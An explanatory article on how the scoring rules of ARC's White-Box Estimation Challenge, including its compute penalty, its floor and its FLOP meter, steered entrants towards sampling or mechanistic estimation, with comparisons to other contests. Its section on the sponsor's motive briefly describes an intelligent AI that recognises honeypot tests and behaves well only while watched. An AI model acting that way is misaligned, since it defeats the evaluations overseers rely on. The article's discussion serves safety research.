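# How scoring formulas in AI safety competitions steer which methods get submitted

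## What a competition score does, and the challenge used as the main example

In a research competition, a sponsor publishes a problem, invites anyone to submit solutions, and pays for the ones that do best on a measure announced in advance. Machine-learning researchers have run such contests for decades. Groups working on AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) also run them, partly to bring outsiders to problems that few people study.

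Most of these contests have the same parts. The task specifies what an entry takes as input and what it must output. The organisers run each entry on a set of test cases, such as photographs to label or networks to analyse. A scoring formula turns the entry's answers into a single number, sometimes adjusted for the computing power the entry used. While the contest is open, a public leaderboard ranks entrants by that number, so everyone can see how far ahead the leader is and can test a change by submitting it. With enough submissions, an entrant can tune a method to the quirks of the leaderboard's test cases. Careful organisers therefore finish with a private re-evaluation, which scores entries on new test cases that no entrant has had feedback on. Score prizes go to the entrants ranked highest by the formula, and judged prizes go to those who, in a panel's opinion, have the best idea, write-up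 or evidence.

A competition's sponsor almost always wants a useful method or a better understanding of something, and uses a score as a proxy because a program can compute one. Entrants earn money and rank from the score, so they have reason to adopt any method that improves it, whether or not the method serves the sponsor's purpose.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose a call centre wants to solve its customers' problems quickly, so it starts paying staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour. Before the bonus, that number was a fair sign of good service, since skilled staff solved problems faster. With the bonus, the easiest way to finish more calls is to hang up on difficult customers, which raises the number but makes the service worse. A competition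 deliberately recreates this situation by offering a large prize to a crowd of strangers, who look for the easiest way to win it. As a result, a gap between score and goal that a researcher working alone would never run into can decide the winner.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026 is a good case study because its organisers said beforehand what kind of method they hoped to see, then changed the rules between rounds. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work on keeping advanced AI systems from acting against people's intentions, sponsored the challenge. AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, ran the grading.

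An entry is a program that receives the weights of a neural network and must predict the average output of each neuron in the last layer over random inputs, within a fixed limit on arithmetic. The organisers count that arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOPs) so that faster hardware gives no advantage. "White-box" means that entrants can see the network's weights as well as its outputs.

The networks are multilayer perceptrons, about the simplest kind there is. Numbers enter at one end and pass through a series of layers. In each layer, every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. If x is the input, W₁, W₂ and so on are the tables of weights, and h₀ = x, then

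hₗ = ReLU(Wₗ hₗ₋₁) for each layer l from 1 to L,

and the entrant must estimate the average of each entry of the final h when every entry of x comes from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. (Statisticians also call this distribution Gaussian.) The number of neurons in a layer is the width n, and the number of layers L is the depth. The weights are random too, with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps the signal from fading or exploding on its way through. Nobody has trained these networks, and they do nothing useful.

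No formula gives the true averages exactly, so AIcrowd approximates them by running each network on a very large number of random inputs. It scores an entry by the mean squared error of its last-layer estimates (the average squared difference between them and AIcrowd's averages), adjusted for the compute the entry used. Entrants also return estimates for the earlier layers, but these don't affect the ranking. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), scoring only the last layer keeps the contest to one well-defined problem, whereas scoring every layer would mix many problems together.

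### A toy network, by sampling and by formula

Suppose a network has one input x and one neuron, which outputs ReLU(x). Sampling, also called Monte Carlo, estimates the network's average output by drawing some values of x, running them through the network and averaging the results. Four draws of 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and −0.1 give outputs of 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.2. The true average is about 0.399, so four draws are far too few. With 100 draws the typical error is about 0.058, and reducing it tenfold, to about 0.006, takes 10,000 draws, or a hundred times the work.

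The other way is to calculate. If a neuron's weighted sum has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output after ReLU is

μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* traces this formula to a 1999 paper by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton. Here μ is 0 and σ is 1, and the formula gives 0.399 without a single draw.

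Adding a layer shows where calculation gets hard. Two neurons receive the same x, A with weight 1 and B with weight −1. A outputs x when x is positive, B outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. A last neuron, C, outputs ReLU(A − B). Since A − B equals x, the true average of C is again 0.399.

An estimator that works layer by layer cannot use that shortcut. It computes a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341 for both A and B. If it treats them as independent, it gets a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682 for A − B, and the formula returns 0.329, which is 17% too low. But A and B are never active together, so their covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together, is −0.159. Including it raises the variance of A − B to 1 and the estimate to the correct 0.399.

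If C outputs ReLU(A − 2B) instead, the true average is still 0.399, because B only matters when A − 2B is negative, and ReLU then outputs 0. The estimate from means and covariances is 0.432, about 8% too high, because the formula assumes a bell curve and the distribution of A − 2B is lopsided.

Mechanistic estimation means calculating a network's behaviour from its weights this way, without running it on sampled inputs. Mean propagation treats neurons as independent, while covariance propagation also tracks their covariances. Cumulant propagation extends this to higher-order cumulants. Cumulants are a series of statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution differs from normal. An estimator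 that tracked third-order cumulants could correct for the lopsidedness of A − 2B.

Mean propagation is appealing because it needs much less compute than sampling. AIcrowd estimates that sampling needs about 10,000 runs, or roughly 10 billion FLOPs, to reach 1% accuracy on a network 256 neurons wide and 8 layers deep, and that mean propagation gets similar accuracy with about 1 million FLOPs. The estimate for mean propagation looks optimistic because, as AIcrowd itself explains, the correlations that the method ignores build up layer by layer, and the toy network already shows a 17% error after two layers.

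### Why the sponsor wants to avoid sampling

The Alignment Research Center states the underlying question in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*: "Are there unusual situations in which the system would undermine human control?" A tester could stage many situations in which misbehaviour seems easy and safe ("honey pots") and watch what the system does. But a highly intelligent system may recognise these tests and behave well in all of them, in which case the results would reveal little about how it would behave elsewhere.

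Sampling also fails on rare events, even without deception. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need around 10¹⁸ runs to measure it directly. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total. Real networks will not divide so neatly into separate conditions, and this method depends on first establishing that the conditions are independent.

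"Mechanistic" is harder to define than "doesn't sample". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's programme, uses the working rule of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *Competing with sampling* illustrates the rule with a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred trial inputs, although a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the ones counts only the hundred inputs it checked, so its estimate is 100 divided by the number of possible inputs.

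That is a strange way to reason for most purposes, and if the network always outputs 1, the sampler is right. The reasoning makes more sense when training may have shaped the network to look good on exactly the inputs a tester would try. The rule also allows an estimator to pick at random which parts of a network to examine closely, as long as it draws no conclusions about the rest.

The long-term hope is to follow a model through training, estimate from its weights how often it would do something catastrophic, and train it to lower that estimate. Work on random networks is still far from this goal. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons) compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so a method that works on random networks might be extended to follow each step of training.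 The organisation expects that extension to be much harder than the base case.

### What the sponsor could already do

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest's starting point, a form of cumulant propagation that beats sampling on networks that are wide and not too deep. The algorithm starts with the exact cumulants of the input distribution. At each weighted sum, it combines the current cumulants with the weights. At each ReLU, it approximates the new cumulants from the old ones using the leading terms of a series. The final means are the estimate.

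The user picks K, the highest order of cumulant to track. Higher orders generally give better accuracy on wide networks, but the computation required rises steeply. A full table of third-order cumulants for 256 neurons has 256³ entries, about 17 million. Storing these tables more compactly cuts the running time by roughly a factor of n, which accounts for most of the advantage over sampling.

Wu and colleagues proved that, at a fixed depth, the compact version reaches a given mean squared error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, and requires a fairly small target error. The evidence for ReLU comes from experiments on networks up to 256 wide. At that width, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 layers, they began to lose to sampling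 once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the network's outputs, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, which would explain why accuracy improves with width and worsens with depth.

They also ran quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sampled inputs evenly instead of drawing them independently, and found it improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

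In a test that bears directly on the safety motive, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability of a rare event. Sampling with N inputs is useless once that probability falls well below 1/N. With about the same compute, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. The contest tested only ordinary averages, not rare events.

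### What the organisers asked for and what they expected

Entrants could use any method. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* (2026) listed sampling, white-box analysis and hybrids as acceptable, and the Alignment Research Center said people should use whichever methods perform best. It also said it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to avoid sampling entirely. At the July town hall, the organisers made a slightly weaker forecast that cumulant propagation would "probably" beat quasi-Monte Carlo in the long run. They added that better forms of Monte Carlo interested them less as research.

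The score's effect therefore depended on whether the forecast was right. If the most accurate method entrants could find was mechanistic, the score would draw them towards the research the sponsor wanted. But the prize money would go to sampling if some form of it was more accurate, or just easier to get working in a few weeks. The organisers hedged with a judged prize for the method that most improved their understanding of the problem, but most of the money depended on the score.

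The organizers also encouraged entrants to use large language models. One of their stated reasons for holding the contest was to see how far such models could get by hill-climbing, which means making one small change after another and keeping those that improve a score. Using models this way also makes the search for whatever the formula rewards more thorough, whether or not the organizers intended to reward it.

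A competition can't simply require a mechanistic method, because nobody has a formal definition for a grader to apply. The sponsor has looked for a substitute, as Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. They had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, in the sense that its squared errors, added up over larger and larger budgets, have a finite total. The total for sampling is infinite, because its squared error after N samples falls as 1/N, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the conjecture had held, researchers and AI systems might have found mechanistic estimators just by searching for estimators with a finite total.

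An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Hilton and colleagues think it only slightly weakens their main conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always at least match sampling. The test had another weakness, which is that quasi-Monte Carlo estimators often pass it even though they are not mechanistic. A sampler could therefore still have won a contest scored on this measure.

### The three rounds

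The contest had a warm-up round without prize money and two paid phases, on networks of different shapes.

| Round | Dates in 2026 | Width × depth | FLOP budget per network | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 28 May to mid-June | 256 × 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1 | Opened 18 June, scheduled to end 31 July | 256 × 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | Open by 26 August, closed 17 October | 1,024 × 16 | 2⁴¹ (about 2.2 × 10¹²) | $100,000 |

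AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) presented the fourfold increase in depth as a harder version of the same problem. The leading Phase 1 entries tended to use variations of sampling. In response, the organisers changed the networks' shape again, making them wider and shallower so that methods in the style of cumulant propagation could compete better, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

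In both paid phases, the prize ranking comes from a private re-evaluation on newly generated networks. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026), the participant marius_binner had noticed a submission that used exactly the same number of FLOPs on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones, and asked whether the rules allowed people to fit their methods to the public set. The organisers answered that only the newly generated networks would count.

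The budgets differed greatly between rounds, but each was enough to run roughly 65,000 inputs through a network. One input takes about two FLOPs per weight, a multiplication and an addition, which comes to about 1 million FLOPs in the warm-up, 4.2 million in Phase 1 and 34 million in Phase 2. Plain sampling could therefore reach about the same accuracy in every round, relative to the variance of the network's outputs. The ratio of depth to width, which governs the conjectured error of cumulant propagation, rose from 1/32 in the warm-up to 1/8 in Phase 1, then fell to 1/64 in Phase 2.

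## How a compute penalty and its floor determine the best entry

Entrants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge could use their whole compute budget on every network, but doing so came at a price. For each test network, the grader multiplies the mean squared error of the last-layer estimates by a compute penalty:

score = MSE × max(0.1, C/B)

B is the budget, and C is the compute that the entry used on that network. Until Phase 2, C also included an amount added for running time that the compute meter could not count. The ranking depends on the average of these scores over all the test networks, and lower is better. In an example from AIcrowd's *Scoring Model*, an estimator with an MSE of 0.000967 that uses 30% of its budget scores 0.00029.

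The penalty shrinks as an entry uses less compute, down to a floor at 10% of the budget. If an entry exceeds the budget on a network, the grader replaces its predictions for that network with zeros and sets the penalty factor to 1.

### How much compute to spend

Suppose that an estimator's error falls as a power of its compute, so that MSE = A × C⁻ᵃ for some constant A. The exponent a measures how quickly extra compute pays off. Below the floor the factor stays at 0.1, so more compute always improves the score. Above the floor, the score is

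A × C⁻ᵃ × C/B = (A/B) × C¹⁻ᵃ.

If a is greater than 1, doubling the compute more than halves the error, so the entrant scores best by using the whole budget. If a is less than 1, doubling the compute cuts the error by less than half, so the entrant scores best by stopping at the floor. For plain sampling, a is exactly 1 because doubling the number of samples halves the squared error. A plain sampler therefore gets the same score, A/B, whether it uses 10% of the budget or all of it.

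*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), jamesrahenry's survey of participants' write-ups, reports an estimate that a single sample has a variance of about 0.0405 on the Phase 1 networks. One run takes 4.2 million FLOPs and the budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹, so plain sampling should score 0.0405 × 4.2 million / (2.72 × 10¹¹), or about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. The grader's own sampler, run for comparison, scored 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. In the forum thread *A bet on a floor, filed before the reveal*, someone replying on the organisers' behalf confirmed the reasoning and added that this reasoning sets no limit on methods that calculate, or that combine calculation with sampling.

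Those methods depart from the simple power law in two ways. A calculation usually has some bias, an error that extra samples cannot remove. If the squared bias is b², the variance of one sample is V and each sample uses compute c, then n samples give a mean squared error of b² + V/n. Above the floor the score is (Vc + b²cn)/B, which gets worse with every extra sample, so the entrant should take only enough samples to reach the floor.

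A calculation may also use a fixed amount of compute c₀ before drawing the first sample. If there is no bias, the score is then (Vc + Vc₀/n)/B. This improves as n grows, because the fixed compute is spread over more samples, so the entrant should use the whole budget. If there is also a bias, the best number of samples is √(Vc₀/(b²c)), provided that the total compute this requires is between the floor and the budget.

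### What entrants measured

The write-up *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes submission 324497, a Phase 1 sampler whose inputs are more representative than independent draws. It pairs each input with its negative, which makes the sample mean exactly zero, and then rescales the inputs so that their covariances exactly match those of the input distribution.

With 5,000 samples, this estimator used 7.97% of the budget and scored 3.85 × 10⁻⁷. Its compute use was below the floor, so it could have drawn more samples and improved its accuracy without increasing the penalty. At the same compute per sample, it would have reached the floor at about 6,270 samples. If its error falls as 1/n, its score there would be 3.85 × 10⁻⁷ × 5,000/6,270, or about 3.07 × 10⁻⁷, and drawing more samples would not change it. The participant tried 10,000 samples, which used 15.93% of the budget and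 scored 2.88 × 10⁻⁷.

That is 6% better than the prediction. Taken at face value, the two graded scores imply an exponent of about 1.1. But when the participant tested both versions locally on 100 networks, doubling the samples reduced the error by a factor of only 1.73, which implies an exponent of about 0.8. One test suggests that extra samples help and the other that they hurt, so the true exponent is probably close to 1. Another participant, violeta, fitted the exponent for a different sampler using between 4,000 and 32,000 samples, and jamesrahenry reports the result as 1.04, with a 90% interval from 0.84 to 1.24.

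The write-up's summary wrongly describes the largest sample count at the floor as the optimum, with both sides "strictly worse". The derivation a few lines later correctly shows that the score is flat beyond that point, so doubling the samples again would gain nothing. This supports the participant's main conclusion that a sampler that has reached the floor can improve its score only by achieving lower variance with the same number of FLOPs.

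Samplers with better-placed inputs don't follow the 1/n rule so closely. Kiraz (2026), in *Compute-Aware Randomized QMC for Deep ReLU Mean Estimation*, varied the number of samples in a quasi-Monte Carlo estimator and had AIcrowd grade each version:

| Samples | Share of budget | MSE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 18.85% | 2.123 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.001 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20,000 | 31.35% | 1.062 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.327 × 10⁻⁷ |
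| 27,000 | 42.28% | 8.491 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.590 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 40,000 | 62.58% | 6.114 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.827 × 10⁻⁷ |

The exponent relating error to sample count is about 1.4 between 12,000 and 20,000 samples and about 0.8 between 20,000 and 40,000, so the best score is near 20,000. Kiraz put forward the version with 20,000 samples, although 40,000 gave a 42% lower error. The exact optimum is uncertain because 18,500 samples scored within 1% of the best version and Kiraz compared all versions on the same 50 networks. Scores were 20% worse at 12,000 samples and 15% worse at 40,000.

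Some methods scored better by using far more compute than the floor. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048, arranged to cover all directions evenly. When skye_nygaard used only part of the set, the error varied roughly as the number of inputs to the power −1.2. Half the set would therefore use half the compute but have 2.3 times the error, making the score about 15% worse. Running the full set through a Phase 1 network in the ordinary way takes about 2.77 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, slightly more than the whole budget. With faster matrix multiplication, skye_nygaard reduced this to 64.19% of the budget and scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷.

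Above the floor, the score is error times compute, so cutting the arithmetic by 10% improves the score as much as cutting the error by 10%. Entrants worked on both. jamesrahenry describes how pranay212 reorganised the algebra of one entry and improved its score by 7.5% with almost no change in its error. Andrei Bulzan, whose best entry was also among the leaders, found a variant that reduced the error by a factor of 1.84, but abandoned it because it used too much compute. Reducing the compute needed for matrix multiplication is useful in itself, but it doesn't help explain why a network behaves as it does, which is what the sponsor wanted. The variant Bulzan abandoned might have been more interesting.

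### What the floor does to cheap methods

A formula that multiplies error by compute has to limit the discount for using little compute. Without a limit, an entry that returned all zeros and did no arithmetic would get a perfect score of 0. Serious methods would also be ranked in the wrong order. On the warm-up networks, mean propagation has an error of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ and uses 2.7 million FLOPs, while covariance propagation has an error of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ and uses 404 million. Multiplying each method's error by the share of the compute budget it uses gives 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ for mean propagation and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for covariance propagation, so the method with 20 times the error would win easily. AIcrowd explains that the floor ensures that "extremely cheap but inaccurate estimators cannot dominate".

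The floor corrects that ordering, but it also removes most of the reward for using little compute. The covariance estimator, which AIcrowd supplied as an example in the starter kit, uses about 0.6% of the warm-up budget. Its score is its error divided by 10, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and would be the same if it used 16 times as much compute.

Phase 1 entrant keenanpepper discovered this by accident after training a sampling-free estimator on about 500,000 networks. The estimator used around 13% of the compute budget. According to jamesrahenry, one component accounted for 61% of that compute and did almost nothing. Removing it would have cut the estimator's use to about 5% of the budget but improved the score by only 23%, because reductions below 10% don't improve the score.

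An entrant whose method uses less compute than the floor has good reason to use the remainder. After running the covariance estimator in the warm-up, an entrant could still run about 6,100 sampled inputs before the penalty began to rise. Averaging the two estimates is an obvious choice, since the bias in the calculation and the random noise in the samples are largely unrelated. The Phase 2 write-up *Complementary errors beat either branch* describes a blend of 75% covariance propagation and 25% sampling, which used 9.345% of the budget and improved the score by 25%. The floor, which AIcrowd introduced to keep out trivial entries, thus also encouraged people with mechanistic methods to add some sampling.

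In Phase 1, the bundled covariance estimator scored 6.62 × 10⁻⁶, ten times worse than plain sampling, and most of that gap came from the floor. The estimator would still have used about 0.6% of the budget, because the depth and the budget had both grown fourfold. With no floor it would have scored around 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, ahead of plain sampling but behind the better samplers. jamesrahenry found calculation and plain sampling about level at equal compute on networks of the same shape. A higher floor would have widened the gap. One version of AIcrowd's challenge page sets the floor at 50%, which would have made the covariance estimator's score five times worse and left a full-budget sampler's unchanged.

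keenanpepper also measured how much the floor would reduce the benefit of a much better calculation. An estimator that received the true means and covariances at every layer beat sampling by a factor of 4.7 for the same arithmetic. On the contest's score the advantage shrank to between 1.4 and 2.0.

A larger budget allows more samples, which reduce random noise but not the bias of a calculation. In a blend of sampling and calculation, the best weight on the calculation therefore falls as the budget grows. The participant trim_qewas refitted such a blend for a budget 64 times larger and found that the best weight on the calculation was zero. An organiser who wants entrants to work on approximate calculations should therefore be careful about setting large budgets.

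### Overruns and uneven networks

If an entry overruns its compute budget on a network, that network is scored as a prediction of all zeros and loses its compute discount. A prediction of all zeros has an error of about 0.83 on the warm-up networks, so one failure among 50 networks adds 0.83/50, or about 0.017, to an average that might otherwise be near 10⁻⁶. AIcrowd's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the error of a zero prediction as about 0.5, which would make the addition 0.01. Either amount takes the entry out of contention. The same penalty applies if the program crashes, runs too long or returns an array of the wrong shape.

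No improvement in accuracy can make up for a failure, so entrants left a safety margin. Using all 65,536 of pranay212's input pairs was more accurate but left no margin on difficult networks. A version with about 62,000 pairs ran into time-limit failures, and the final entry used 56,000. jamesrahenry quotes pranay212 as reasoning that "one failed MLP is much worse than a small average gain". Another participant, nitiz_khanal, chose a sample count that would stay within budget even if none of the entry's compute-saving shortcuts worked.

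An entry that fails on one network in a thousand has about a 5% chance of failing at least once across 50 networks, and the private re-evaluation used networks that nobody could check in advance. This favors methods whose compute use is predictable. An estimator that adapts to each network, say by skipping neurons that rarely activate, has to leave enough room in its compute budget for a network where it can skip almost none.

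Adapting the amount of sampling to each network brings less than one might expect. jamesrahenry credits Team Puffi with pointing out that the final score can be split into two parts:

final score = (mean error × mean factor) + covariance of error and factor

Suppose a plain sampler spends half the budget on each of two networks and has errors of 1 and 3, in some small unit. The mean error is 2, the mean factor is 0.5 and the score is 1. If the sampler instead spends 30% on the easy network and 70% on the hard one, the errors become 1.67 and 2.14. The mean error falls to 1.90, but the covariance between error and factor rises from 0 to 0.05, so the score is still 1. An entrant gains nothing from this change, even though it improves average accuracy.

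For Team Puffi's better entry, the covariance between error and factor was tiny. Its mean error of 1.894 × 10⁻⁷ multiplied by its mean factor of 0.4830 gives 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, close to its actual score of 9.09 × 10⁻⁸. Team Puffi's *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* also describes a version that used 10.5% less compute, but its error was 19.2% higher and its score 6.8% worse. The compute saving didn't make up for the higher error, although the two versions also oriented their inputs differently.

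### Other ways to charge for compute

The simplest alternative is to rank entries by error alone and disqualify any that exceed a hard cap on compute. Entrants whose error keeps falling with more compute would then use as much as the cap allows, and Kiraz would have preferred 40,000 samples to 20,000. Entrants would also get no credit for using less compute. The covariance estimator scored ten times worse than plain sampling in Phase 1, but under a cap it would have scored about a hundred times worse, because its error was around 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ and a full-budget sampler's was 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

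Organisers could also plot each entry's error against its compute use and mark the frontier, meaning every entry that no other entry beats on both. Mean propagation and covariance propagation would each stay on the frontier until someone found a more accurate method that used the same compute or less. The graph would have shown the Alignment Research Center where calculation already competes with sampling, which a single ranking does not show. Awarding prizes would be harder, because a frontier has no first place and one sampler could fill much of the graph by changing its number of samples. The organisers would need to set a few compute limits and award a prize at each.

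The MicroNet Challenge (2019), a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, fixed the accuracy and had entrants compete on cost. A network had to classify at least 75% of test images correctly on the ImageNet dataset, or 80% on CIFAR-100, or reach a set quality at predicting text. Among the networks that qualified, the score was

(parameters / baseline's parameters) + (operations / baseline's operations),

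where the baseline was an established network for the task. In an example from the MicroNet Challenge rules, an ImageNet entry with 3 million parameters and 500 million operations scores 3/6.9 + 500/1,170, or about 0.86. The baseline itself scores 2.

Accuracy beyond the target did not improve an entry's score, so entrants had reason to trade any surplus for a smaller network. OSI AI's MicroNet Challenge entry reached 80.04% accuracy on CIFAR-100, four correct images out of 10,000 more than it needed, and its score of 0.0058 put it among the leaders. An ImageNet entry with 74.962% accuracy fell 19 images short of the 37,500 required. The winning scores were 0.1295 on ImageNet and 0.0044 on CIFAR-100. The difference is probably due in part to an oversized CIFAR-100 baseline, which had five times as many parameters as the ImageNet baseline even though it worked on much smaller images.

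When a score adds a storage term and an operations term, an entrant who has cut storage to almost nothing gains little from cutting it again and has to reduce operations instead. If the score multiplied the two terms, halving either one would always halve the score, however small that term already was. OSI AI's entry had nearly equal terms, with 0.0030 for storage and 0.0028 for operations.

The MicroNet Challenge rules also determined which savings counted. An 8-bit parameter counted as a quarter of a 32-bit one, so entrants could improve their scores by storing numbers less precisely. They got no credit for skipping multiplications by zeros that appear only while the network runs, such as those ReLU produces. This kind of saving did count in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, and Team Puffi built part of its entry around it.

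Compute played a smaller part in the AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source software for security flaws and repaired them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US military, ran the contest. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) awards up to 2 points for proving that a flaw exists, 6 for a working patch, and 1 for judging correctly whether a report of a suspected flaw is true. The value of each falls steadily with time, down to half at the deadline. For each piece of software, the grader adds up the points and multiplies them by

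1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate.

Because of the fourth power, occasional mistakes reduce a score only slightly, while mass guessing reduces it heavily. A system that is right half the time keeps 94% of its points, but one that is right a tenth of the time keeps only 34%. The penalty for delay also leaves some room for checking. Suppose a system is 60% sure of a patch at the start and could be 90% sure by halfway through. Submitting at once is worth 0.6 × 6, or 3.6 points on average, and waiting until halfway is worth 0.9 × 4.5, or about 4. Waiting until the deadline would lower the average to 2.7.

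A system could also earn points for stating which patch repaired which flaw. A correct pairing added half the combined value of the patch and the proof of the flaw, and a wrong one subtracted the same amount. For example, a proof and a patch submitted halfway through were worth 6 points together, so a correct pairing raised the total to 9 and a wrong one lowered it to 3, before the accuracy multiplier. A system therefore did best to state a pairing only when it was more likely right than wrong. This rule rewarded well-calibrated confidence, which a formula based on average error does not do.

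DARPA set hard caps on computing costs, with one budget for cloud computing and another for commercial language models. Staying well below them earned no extra points. If a system ran out of budget, its later submissions did not count, but it kept the points it had already earned. This rule is much gentler than the White-Box Estimation Challenge's overrun rule, and it let a team plan to use nearly all of its budget without risking its earlier points. DARPA also acknowledged that its scoring formula might contain loopholes, and said it could disqualify teams for exploiting one without addressing vulnerabilities.

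## What the compute meter counted, and what entrants moved outside it

A compute penalty influences entrants only through the way the organisers measure compute. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, that measurement came mainly from flopscope, a library that stands in for NumPy, the usual Python package for arithmetic on large tables of numbers. When an entry uses flopscope to multiply two matrices, the library does the multiplication and calculates the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) from the matrices' dimensions. The count is the same on a laptop and on a large server, so AIcrowd's *Manage Your FLOP Budget* described the score as "hardware-independent".

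But an entry is a Python program, and a program can do arithmetic without calling flopscope. The Phase 1 rules allowed this. Entrants could bundle other numerical libraries, or code they had compiled themselves, and AIcrowd charged for the time it took. If F is the number of counted FLOPs and R is the residual time in seconds (the running time outside flopscope's operations), the charged compute was

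C = F + 10¹¹ × R.

An entry that did nothing else could therefore exchange the whole Phase 1 budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs for 2.72 seconds of residual time. AIcrowd called the conversion rate "unfavorable" because arithmetic outside flopscope was supposed to use more of the budget than the same arithmetic inside it.

### The price of a second

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) describes 10¹¹ FLOPs a second as roughly the speed of one processor core. In a reply, the participant thylinao calculated that a modern core is faster. It can start two vector instructions per clock cycle, each doing 16 multiplications and 16 additions on 32-bit numbers. At 3 billion cycles a second, that makes 2 × 32 × 3 × 10⁹, or about 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs a second. A well-written program for multiplying large matrices gets 1.5 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹¹ in practice, so even on one core, entrants could do 1.5 to 2 times as much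 computation as the rate counted.

The number of cores mattered much more. Until August, entries ran on 16 virtual processors, which AIcrowd's later figures imply were eight physical cores, but the meter counted each second as if only one core were running. Eight cores could do 1.2 to 1.6 trillion FLOPs in a second, 12 to 16 times the 0.1 trillion that the meter counted.

With plain sampling, the full budget covered about 65,000 inputs inside flopscope and gave a score of around 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. Outside it, the same budget could cover between 780,000 and a million inputs, and the score would fall to between 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ and 5.2 × 10⁻⁸. On paper, the crudest method in the contest could therefore beat Team Puffi's elaborate sampler, which scored 9.09 × 10⁻⁸, just by running outside flopscope. A real entry would do less well, since no program keeps eight cores fully busy and generating random inputs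 also takes time.

Samplers also had the most to gain from the discount. Sampling is almost entirely large matrix multiplications, which existing libraries already spread efficiently over many cores. Its error also keeps falling with extra compute, whereas a calculation's bias may not fall. AIcrowd found that some participants were "effectively running efficient Monte Carlo sampling outside the metered path", and that some had bundled customised versions of NumPy and compiled matrix libraries to do this.

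The forum post *Recommendation* reports that counted operations made up less than 0.001 of the charged compute of top submissions, and that identical files scored quite differently at different times because running time depends on how busy the grading machines are. Such a ranking partly measures programming skill and luck with the server. AIcrowd found the vast majority of a random sample of submissions unaffected, which is reassuring about the average entrant but less so about the prize-winning entries at the top of the leaderboard.

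### What residual time cost everyone else

Residual time still counted against entrants who did all their arithmetic in flopscope, because Python takes a little time to issue each call. skibidi toilet (2026), in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, measured about 11 microseconds of this overhead for each of 10,402 calls, which adds up to 0.114 seconds, or 4% of the budget.

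Added residual time could outweigh real savings in compute and memory. skye_nygaard rewrote an entry to give identical output with 524 million fewer counted FLOPs and 83% less memory. The saving was enough to offset 5.2 milliseconds of residual time, but the new version added about 2.2 seconds.

There was also a small risk that a timing error would put an entry over budget. skibidi toilet's entry failed this way once in 1,600 test evaluations, when the timer on a heavily loaded machine attributed too much time to it. Such an error could add 85% of a network's budget to the 41% the entry normally used.

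Changes in how running time was divided could alter a score even when the method stayed the same. During the warm-up, the participant jamespayor submitted the same code on consecutive days. The second submission got a much larger penalty, although its FLOPs and total running time were the same. In AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions*, the organisers explained that they had changed how flopscope divided running time between its categories and had re-evaluated every submission.

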